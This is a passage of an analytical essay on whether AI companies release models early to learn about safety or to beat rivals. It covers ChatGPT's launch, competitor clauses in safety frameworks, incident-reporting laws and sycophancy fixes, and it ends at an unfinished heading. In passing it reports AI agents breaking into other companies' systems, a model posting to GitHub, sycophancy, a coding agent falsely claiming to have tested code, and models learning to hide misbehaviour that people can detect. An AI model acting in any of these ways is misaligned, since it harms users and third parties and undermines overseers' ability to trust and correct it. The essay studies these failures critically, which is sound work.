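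A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let C be the sales a company expects to lose by waiting, R the value of the good reputation it expects to gain, and S the value it places on safety for its own sake. A company that cares only about money will wait if R is greater than C. One that also cares about safety will wait if R + S is greater than C. The delay therefore tells the two apart only when

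R < C < R + S.

R may have been larger than it looked. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. When Anthropic amended a core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Amodei denies that warning people about AI is good marketing. Any such benefit appeared years later, so it matters here only if Anthropic expected it in 2022.

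The objection about C seems stronger to me. Hardly anybody knew in 2022 how much a popular chatbot would be worth. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI's staff, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it did. If so, the sacrifice is weaker evidence of Anthropic's values.

The 2022 delay also did not commit Anthropic to anything afterwards. *What could be more topical on the EAF* lists Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, among the models that broke with the supposed "second-best" policy. Critics can fairly say that one delay was a poor guide to later releases. The restriction on Mythos is better evidence of restraint, because by 2026 Anthropic knew how much a popular model could earn.

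Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, and Altman objected to it. According to the New York Times, he complained that it seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's, and told colleagues that this was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as an academic study of how the public can judge the intentions of companies and countries. Altman's complaint was about the damage a board member's criticism could do, and did not address whether the paper was right about Anthropic's delay.

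### Can a company afford to wait?

These cases don't isolate the effect of being first, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold different products, had different partners and raised money in different ways. If Anthropic had launched in 2022, it might be even larger now, or it might be smaller because it wouldn't have had the benefit of a market that OpenAI had already spent a lot of money and effort creating. The two late starters are also famous partly because they survived. Inflection AI started late too, releasing its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023, and within a year Microsoft had hired most of its staff.

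Still, the difference between consumers and businesses is large enough to take seriously. ChatGPT was first to reach a mass audience, and Sensor Tower estimated that it still had the largest one in 2026, even though Google and Meta could offer rival chatbots to billions of people. Business customers have been easier for rivals to win over. A company that buys access to a model can try another on the same work and compare the results and the bill. This puts pressure on prices. Anthropic's filing shows that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

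The same filing can be used to roughly estimate what a delay would cost today. If Anthropic's whole growth curve had been pushed back by three months, the company would have earned $11.6 billion in the third quarter, as it did in the second, instead of $17 billion. That is $5.4 billion less, or about a third. This is a large sum, but the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Delaying one model would normally cost much less, because customers can keep paying for the previous one. If customers left for good, the loss would continue into later quarters, which is a real danger with consumers.

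Waiting has become financially riskier. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, it would need 13 years to earn that much revenue. It therefore depends on rapid growth, and a delay that only disappointed investors in 2022 could now leave it unable to pay for computing it has already ordered. That would take a long halt across all its products, though, which safety testing seldom requires.

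A delay of a few months probably wouldn't ruin an established AI company, especially one that sells mainly to businesses. Anthropic and Google both recovered after waiting while the market was forming, when delay is most damaging. The risk is much greater for a start-up with one product and little cash, or for a company trying to be the first to build a consumer habit. ChatGPT's lead suggests that such a habit can last for years, so a company that hopes to create the next one has a strong commercial reason to release early, whether or not it expects to learn anything about safety.

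## What do launch decisions show about motives?

The preparations for a launch are better evidence of a company's motives than the results. ChatGPT won OpenAI an enormous audience, but that doesn't prove OpenAI launched it to get one. A company that releases a product to learn about safety should decide beforehand what to measure, tell the staff who will measure it, and base the launch date on when the product and the monitoring will be ready. A company that releases a product to compete has more reason to base the date on its rivals' launches.

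### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI had a chatbot that its staff found unimpressive. According to a Forbes report quoted in Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues shelved it to work on assistants for particular fields. They reversed course in November, after those alternatives failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI.

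A Reuters report carried by Inside Retail gives a more specific trigger. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 it heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and four people told Reuters that Altman immediately ordered staff to fast-track a competing product. One person recalled the sudden message that "we got to ship this in two weeks". The LessWrong commenter's guess that word of Claude had helped prompt ChatGPT therefore seems right.

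In an account written much nearer the time, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Roose (2023) reported that some OpenAI executives feared a rival would upstage them before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that quickly releasing a product built on an older model would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after staff heard about the plan.

The people who built ChatGPT told The Verge for *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished, because they had just seen Meta's Galactica fail. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, cast the deciding vote for an early release. He and Altman both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

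These versions are compatible, since Schulman may have wanted an early release on principle while Altman wanted one because of Anthropic. But a safety finding was not the reason for choosing 30 November in any of them. Schulman told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that OpenAI's "limited evaluations" had shown the model to be a bit more factual and safe than others. ChatGPT had to pass that check before the deadline, which OpenAI most likely set because of rivalry.

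### Who knew about the launch

Many OpenAI employees, including some in safety functions, didn't realise that ChatGPT's launch had happened, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted in Willison (2023). The board didn't know either. Helen Toner, a member at the time, later said that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter"; OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment (Hetzner, 2024).

OpenAI left some of its safety staff out of the launch, which was odd if it launched to learn about safety. But others were involved. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users gave feedback. He probably didn't mean "everybody" literally, since OpenAI had about 375 employees.

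The best defence of keeping ChatGPT's launch from the board is that hardly anyone thought it would matter. A chief executive might reasonably not trouble the board with a small demonstration of old technology. Most guesses in an internal poll ran from 10,000 to 50,000 users, and people dismissed a suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic. Outside developers had been using the same basic models for almost a year, and OpenAI had tested earlier versions of the chatbot with a private group for months. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team didn't regard ChatGPT as a completely new risk.

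Hypothetical numbers show how much this defence matters. Suppose a company racing a rival doesn't tell some of its safety staff about half of its launches, while a company trying to learn doesn't tell them about a tenth. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should put the chance of a race at 83% after learning that some safety staff weren't told about a launch. But if a company trying to learn would skip the announcement for 40% of its minor launches, the chance of a race is only 56% when the launch is minor. The board's ignorance of the launch is stronger evidence of how Altman dealt with his directors than of why he launched ChatGPT.

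OpenAI's executives expected only 50,000 ChatGPT users, which also counts against the idea that the company was trying to capture the consumer market. ChatGPT was free and had no ads, and each conversation cost the company a few cents. The executives may still have wanted to avoid looking slow beside Anthropic.

Still, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone at once rather than setting the launch up as an experiment. If it wanted to learn from 50,000 people, it could have admitted that many and then decided whether to let in more, as it had done with GPT-3's waiting list.

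Another problem with the argument that the model was already in use is that a free chatbot would bring it to the general public, which was a new risk. The developers already using it knew that language models make things up. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge two years after the launch that the early adopters were comfortable checking its answers, but that "the vast majority of the world" aren't engineers and shouldn't have to be.

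### What OpenAI wanted to find out

Agarwal described ChatGPT as a "research preview", meant partly to fix the model's flaws with feedback from the public. Turley's account is more commercial. He recalled thinking that the team would return after the winter holiday, review the lessons and "see what people want out of an AI assistant".

Staff did real safety work after launch. They looked at the worst examples users had found, discussed how to fix them, and added jailbreaks to the data for training and testing later models. They also had one chatbot attack another and trained ChatGPT on the attacks that worked. But Agarwal said the team hadn't completely missed the jailbreaks, and Leike agreed that OpenAI had known they were possible. Schulman did admit he was surprised by how much people probed and cared about the chatbot's politics. He thought better choices of training data could have reduced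 the problem.

OpenAI had considered waiting until March and launching a chat assistant with GPT-4. By going early, it got more than three months of public experience with a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. This is how iterative deployment is meant to work, and the experience was useful no matter who set the date. OpenAI could have got much of the same experience from a capped trial, but that would have done less to stop Anthropic from being first.

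### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, citing eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) summarised the report. TechBriefly attributes the cut to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead, particularly of open-weight models from companies such as the Chinese start-up DeepSeek.

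OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the finished models, and the company said the two were nearly identical, according to The Decoder.

The reply about automation is partly convincing. If a program can score in an afternoon what used to take people three weeks, a shorter schedule needn't mean weaker testing. That works for questions already written, but a tester inventing a new attack needs time to fail and try again. Automation also doesn't explain a gap in what OpenAI published. Testers can fine-tune a model, training it further for a dangerous task, to learn how much it could help a determined attacker. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini mentions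 such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models.

A company might cut testing because it believed users would teach it more than testers could, but it would then have to watch users more closely to make up for the lost tests. OpenAI was not doing that in the spring of 2025, when its investigators were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The shorter testing schedule is therefore more consistent with competition than with a plan to learn from use.

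A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept the promise. When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version also contained a clause about rivals.

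### If a rival goes first

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these compared a model's risks with those of competitors' models in some way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) analysed the six in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

| Company | When the comparison appeared | What the framework allowed or considered |
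|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024; a narrow emergency clause in 2023 | Weaker safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Weaker safeguards if another developer's high-risk model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025; partly removed that September | Lower security if similar public models have weaker security |
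| Meta | February 2025 | Whether this particular model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | How much the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | How much the model adds to public research and existing tools |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their clauses in any detail. Both argue that strict safeguards on one model don't protect people much if an attacker can use another model that has none. OpenAI said it would weaken its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it would also press for regulation in the United States.

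Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that a company could apply such a clause reliably. It would have to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own would change the total risk. In May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it can hardly be sure about a rival's model.

The reasoning works better for attackers, who can choose the least protected model, than for accidents, which increase with the number of users. Suppose weak safeguards lead to one serious accident a year per million users, and strong ones prevent nine in ten of these. A rival with weak safeguards and 10 million users would cause 10 accidents a year. A company with 800 million users would cause 80 with strong safeguards and 800 if it copied the rival. The clauses mainly cover catastrophic misuse, but a company also has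 to worry about users in crisis.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues also fear that safety standards will erode gradually, with each company accepting a small increase in risk because another already has. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this erosion, but its standards could still fall a long way if that developer is careless enough.

According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind on 24 February 2026, and replaced it with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month. The timing alone proves little about motive, because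 a company growing that fast is often raising money.

These clauses and changes are good evidence that the companies' caution depends on what rivals do. They don't show that the companies care only about winning, because a company that cared only about safety might also refuse a sacrifice that protects nobody. But they have nothing to do with learning from users, because a rival's release doesn't help anyone understand another company's model.

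### Do launch dates follow each other?

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases something, people will bet on the other company following soon after. Companies that release models often will sometimes release them close together by chance, so runs of such launches don't necessarily show that the companies are racing.

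If a company launches something 12 times a year on random days, the chance that it does so in the week after a given rival's launch is

1 − e^(−12 × 7/365) ≈ 21%.

With three such companies, the chance that at least one of them launches in that week is about 50%. A convincing study would have to find more clustering than that and rule out shared causes, such as conferences or new chips that reach every company at about the same time. Evidence that a company moved a date after hearing about a rival, as OpenAI reportedly did in November 2022, is more informative than any number of launches in the same week.

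A company may also respond to a rival by stopping other work. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had impressed users, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put major improvements to ChatGPT first. Asianet Newsable reported from internal memos that OpenAI paused projects including advertising and shopping tools. Both could have brought in money fairly soon, so OpenAI gave up near-term revenue to protect its position with users. A rival's product had changed OpenAI's priorities within weeks. OpenAI had not declared a code red in March 2025, when users began emailing Altman about strange conversations with ChatGPT. The December decision doesn't show that OpenAI cut corners on safety, and a better chatbot may also be a safer one.

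### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a registration statement describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The statement also says that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress compared with competitors and hurt its revenue growth, according to *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026).

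Lawyers put almost every conceivable danger into a prospectus's list of risks, because shareholders can sue over a risk that the company knew about and left out. A warning that safety may cost money therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to spending it. But the warning does make it harder for shareholders to complain later that Anthropic hid its intention to put safety before growth. Anthropic's directors also have to weigh its public-benefit purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and Anthropic says in the prospectus that the two may conflict.

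In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic can sound like a normal company. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow the development of frontier models unless the whole industry does. Its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company with that plan has a strong reason to keep moving, whatever it learns from users.

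Reuters reported that rivalry influenced the share sales too. Many had expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the requirements for a public listing so quickly. He said publicly that he didn't want to rush.

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) predicted that both companies' statements would swing between optimism for investors and caution for regulators as they prepared to sell shares. Axios also reported that Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about how often the models refused requests. This could be a lesson learned from use, since a safeguard that blocks harmless work is badly designed, or it could equally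 be a concession to paying customers. Telling which would require comparing how the models handled harmful and harmless requests before and after the change.

### Delays that cost something

Companies have also slowed down when it was expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by having its attempts scored. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might be critically dangerous as a tool for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays". It also estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to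 run it.

OpenAI's slowdown is better evidence of concern for safety than any essay, since the company gave up research time and computing power that it could have used to compete. But it acted after its own agents had broken into another company's systems, when doing nothing might have brought lawsuits and new laws. The sacrifice was also limited, since the slowdown evidently didn't keep Astra off the market for long. Mowshowitz lists an impressive Astra among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter.

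Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the weights. Thieves could misuse a stolen model, so the better defences protected the public as well as the company's most valuable property. A purely commercial firm might have done the same, so the delay doesn't show how much Anthropic would give up solely to protect the public.

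The company's decision about another model is just as hard to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it did not plan to release an internal "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Withholding a stronger model suggests that a company cares about more than sales, but it can also profit from the model by using it for its own research and keeping it from rivals. Axios noted that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic's limit on Mythos is clearer evidence of a safety motive, because the company named a specific danger and gave the model to organisations that could reduce it.

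Withdrawals are weaker evidence of motive. Meta took down Galactica, Google paused its generation of images of people, and OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but each company acted after public ridicule, when keeping the product up would also have hurt its business. A withdrawal that nobody outside the company had demanded would be more persuasive. OpenAI came close when it paused its own staff's access to its long-task model before the public had heard of the problem.

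### What mixed motives imply

OpenAI probably chose ChatGPT's launch date because of Anthropic, but what the company learned about users and politics is just as true and useful.

Good intentions don't make a launch wise. OpenAI and Anthropic were doing safety work when their models broke into other companies' systems, and a sincere executive can also misjudge what the company will learn from users.

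A company's motive for launching helps predict what it will do when a safety finding threatens the launch date. If OpenAI had chosen ChatGPT's launch date to learn about safety, a bad result in the last week of November 2022 would have been a reason to wait. But Anthropic was apparently about to launch, so the result would have had to be much worse for OpenAI to delay.

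## Are the lessons shared, acted on and useful for stronger systems?

Lessons from early release make AI safer only if the people who build and guard these systems learn of them and change what they do. Companies share what they learn about attackers more readily than about harm to their users. OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic in 2025, but a related failure became more common in a later model. Fixes often stop working as models change, but better ways of measuring and monitoring models have lasted longer.

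### What companies publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. This overstates the decline in disclosure, because 55 of the questions were new, many of the others had become stricter, and the four companies scored for the first time were all below average. But companies also became less willing to cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Anthropic left the researchers to collect its information themselves, and Microsoft declined to take part.

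Seven of the questions are about monitoring after release, and five are about how people use the model.

| Company | Monitoring after release (out of 7) | Usage data (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the seven monitoring questions are about whether a company discloses incidents, one covering security and the other misuse. The rest cover topics such as rewards for people who report flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, and cooperation with governments. A company could therefore match OpenAI's score without disclosing any incidents.

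The missing usage data matters too, because nobody can work out how common a failure is without knowing how much people use the model. If a company reports 100 incidents one year and 200 the next while conversations quadruple, the failure has become half as common, but a reader who sees only the incident counts would think it had become twice as common. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of mental distress are a welcome exception.

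The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* to see what 13 organisations disclose. Over the previous year, the leading organisations made moderate progress in reporting incidents and violations of their rules, and the others made limited progress. Some companies voluntarily share information about security incidents, which helps others detect threats sooner, but the companies that share often overlook broader harm to users and society. The public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are.

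Companies have an obvious reason for this difference, since a report about catching spies makes them look vigilant, while a report about distressed users may become evidence in a lawsuit. Much of what outsiders know about ChatGPT users in crisis came from journalists and bereaved families, and OpenAI published its own estimates only after the first lawsuits.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a code of practice that many developers have signed sets specific deadlines.

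| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a police or public safety agency in the urgent cases |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

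California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

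Most of the lessons from early release fall outside that definition. OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Google wouldn't have had to report bad medical advice in its search summaries. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify, because nobody was physically hurt. European law covers more. Its definition of a serious incident includes one person's death or serious harm to someone's health, if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. A company might still dispute that its chatbot led to a suicide.

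The reports go to officials, and the public sees little of them. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Wan and colleagues note that the EU's code encourages companies to consider publishing their safety documents but doesn't oblige them to. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws. But a rival developer whose system has the same flaw may never hear of it. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. A confidential report to California would have prompted that search only if an official had passed on the warning.

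### What the investigations suggest

The 2026 incidents also tested how much companies would disclose without being compelled. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that European Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the companies' models. It soon demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported.

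The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or be delayed until January, but that officially it was still assessing the companies' replies. Violations can cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

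The AI Act may not cover these incidents. The law exempts research, which some lawyers argue includes testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, Europe's rules would miss some of the most serious AI failures of 2026 because those failures happened before any release.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation in September, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents. The FTC then sent each company about 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according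 to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC had sent such demands to people at other AI companies too, but did not name them.

None of this proves that either company broke the law or hid anything important. Regulators routinely ask for documents that no company would publish. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public far more about their incidents than most companies would have. But they chose what to disclose, and the European regulator evidently thought it needed more information.

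### Did ChatGPT stop flattering people?

After OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let bad behaviour block a release. It kept the promise to test when it released GPT-5 that August. In the test reported in GPT-5's system card, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In real conversations, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users.

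Outside evidence suggests that sycophancy had decreased but not disappeared. In the summer of 2025, before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. That autumn, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered competition mathematics problems to make the statements to be proved false. GPT-5 did better than any other model they tested, but it still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Some of those failures may have been due to mathematical errors rather than sycophancy.

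In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that the 11 chatbot models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming somebody. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. This helps explain why one fix is unlikely to stop the flattery, since any company that trains on user approval will keep pushing its models back towards it.

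These tests measured different things on different models, so they don't show a trend. OpenAI's deployment simulation study provides a more consistent series of measurements for a related failure, replies that encourage users to rely emotionally on the chatbot. In real use, such replies became about two and a half times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. This failure became more common anyway, so adding a test doesn't guarantee that it works.

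It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to let bad behaviour block a release. If a sycophantic model had failed the new test, OpenAI could have retrained it without telling anybody, and outsiders would have seen only a slightly later launch.

Customers also limited how far OpenAI applied the lesson. After complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. There is a reasonable case for letting adults choose a chatbot they like, but OpenAI continued to offer the more sycophantic model for six months after it had a better one.

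### How far lessons carry

Even a lesson that a company applies well may not help with the next model. OpenAI expects its lessons to carry over because it believes AI will improve continuously, so each system should resemble the one before. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that learning this way works best when a company releases models very often with only minor changes. He said some of OpenAI's systems might differ significantly from earlier ones, and he did not find the company's argument convincing.

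When the steps between releases are smaller, fewer fixes fail at once. Suppose that half of all fixes stop working over a year of progress. If a company releases ten models at equal intervals during the year, about 93% of the fixes from each model will still work on the next, because 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times is about a half. The company can then repair the other 7%. If it releases only one model at the end of the year, half the fixes fail together.

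The evidence so far supports both sides. OpenAI could forecast much of what GPT-5.4 would do from conversations with its predecessor, as one would expect if progress were continuous. But the company's controls, which checked one action at a time, were poorly suited to its model for long tasks. A change in how long a model works on its own can therefore make old lessons misleading, even if its other abilities improve smoothly.

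Korzekwa (2023) raised a deeper objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, arguing that advanced AI could do serious harm during development and that its behaviour in tests might not predict its behaviour afterwards. A faulty brake line, by contrast, endangers the public only once the car is on the road, so it makes sense to concentrate on the product in use. A company that waited for lessons from users would have missed the break-ins of 2026, which bore out the warning about harm during development.

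Under OpenAI's own safety framework, if a model could fully automate AI research, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That rule is hard to reconcile with learning mainly from failures in use, because a model just short of the threshold would be nearly as dangerous, and a single missed failure in that model could affect the models it helped to build.

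### When failures disappear from view

Some AI safety researchers worry that learning from visible failures could make the remaining ones harder to find. If a company trains a model not to behave badly and then sees fewer reports, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to avoid only the misbehaviour that people notice. Customers complain about visible misbehaviour, so the company has a commercial reason to train against it even if it hasn't found the cause.

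In a made-up example, a model misbehaves 1,000 times a month and the company detects 800 cases. Training prevents 360 of those 800, turns another 360 into misbehaviour the company can't detect, and leaves 80 visible. The 200 cases the company was already missing continue. Detected cases fall by 90%, from 800 to 80, but actual misbehaviour falls by only 36%, from 1,000 to 640.

This can happen without intention to deceive. Korzekwa describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria simulated evolving organisms and tried to remove any mutation that made them reproduce faster, by testing each mutant in an isolated environment and deleting the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, but kept reproducing quickly elsewhere. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning had a similar effect.

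Incident counts can also fall because people get used to a fault. A programmer whose coding agent saves hours of work may put up with its occasional false claims to have tested the code, and stop reporting them. A company could then release more capable models with more serious faults and hear fewer complaints about each.

None of this shows that the improvements in ChatGPT are fake. OpenAI measured sycophancy in the answers themselves, which users read. The danger is greater for agents, whose users may look only at the finished work. Researchers can study hidden misbehaviour by training a model to cheat, as Anthropic and Redwood Research did, and then checking which methods catch it. They can learn things this way that they can't learn from users, but a company can ignore a worrying experiment more easily than complaints from many angry customers.

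### Practice as the lasting lesson

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that the fixes matter less than the practice each release gives a company's staff in monitoring a system, tracing a fault and withdrawing a bad version. Those skills may be useful when the next model fails in a new way. The quick responses to Bing's outbursts and to the bad GPT-4o update show how useful they can be.

This is a good argument, but practice hasn't made companies reliable. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had been running public AI products for six years, yet a warning from one of its own teams didn't stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. xAI promised to review changes to Grok's instructions properly, then released a disastrous change two months later. Skill also seems to stay within the team that acquired it, so people who are good at withdrawing a chatbot may not run a hacking test safely.

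Some of these skills may also matter less as systems become more capable. Rolling back a chatbot stops most of the harm because the harm comes from its future answers, but rolling back an agent doesn't return stolen data or take back what it has published, as OpenAI found when its long-task model posted on GitHub. With agents, companies need to stop bad actions before they happen, and quick repairs to chatbots give them little practice at that.

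The lessons that have lasted best are built into tools a company uses on every model. OpenAI reused its GPT-3 classifiers to prepare later models, and it now uses stored ChatGPT conversations to help forecast how new versions will behave. Both need updating, as the failure to catch rising emotional reliance shows, but they don't depend on the next model having the same faults as the last.

Knowledge about people also keeps much of its value. Lonely users will confide in a stronger chatbot too, and criminals will keep splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Patches for particular faults have a worse record. Google stopped its search summaries from recommending glue on pizza, and less than two years later the summaries were giving dangerous advice to cancer patients. Lessons that depend on somebody stopping a launch or a test have perhaps the worst record, because that person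 must act on an uncertain warning while the rest of the company wants to go ahead.

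## What evidence would count for or against the claim?

Outsiders could test each of the five premises behind the safety argument if they had the records. The companies hold most of those records, so nobody has properly tested the premises for AI. Medicine offers some guidance, because researchers have spent years measuring what drug trials miss and whether rushed approvals do more harm.

### What each premise predicts

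| Premise | What we would see if it were true | What we would see if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Public use reveals failures that testing misses | Serious failures appear after launch that no earlier test, forecast or complaint described | Testers, staff or earlier users had already described most of them |
| No smaller exposure would reveal them | New serious failures keep turning up as users grow from ten thousand to ten million | Nearly all turn up among staff, partners or the first few thousand users |
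| The company acts on the lessons | Lessons from users sometimes delay or cancel the next launch | Launch dates never move, and the same failures return |
| The lessons carry over | Tests built after one release catch failures in much stronger models | Each big jump in ability makes the old tests useless |
| The lessons are worth the harm | The lessons prevent more harm than the launch caused | The launch harmed more people than its lessons protected |

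Some of the evidence people cite, such as a quick repair after public ridicule, could count for or against the claim. A postponed launch is better evidence that a company acts on its lessons, if the company postponed it because of something users had revealed. A failure discovered after launch supports the first premise only if somebody has searched the earlier test reports and complaints without finding it.

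### Why the evidence is hard to get

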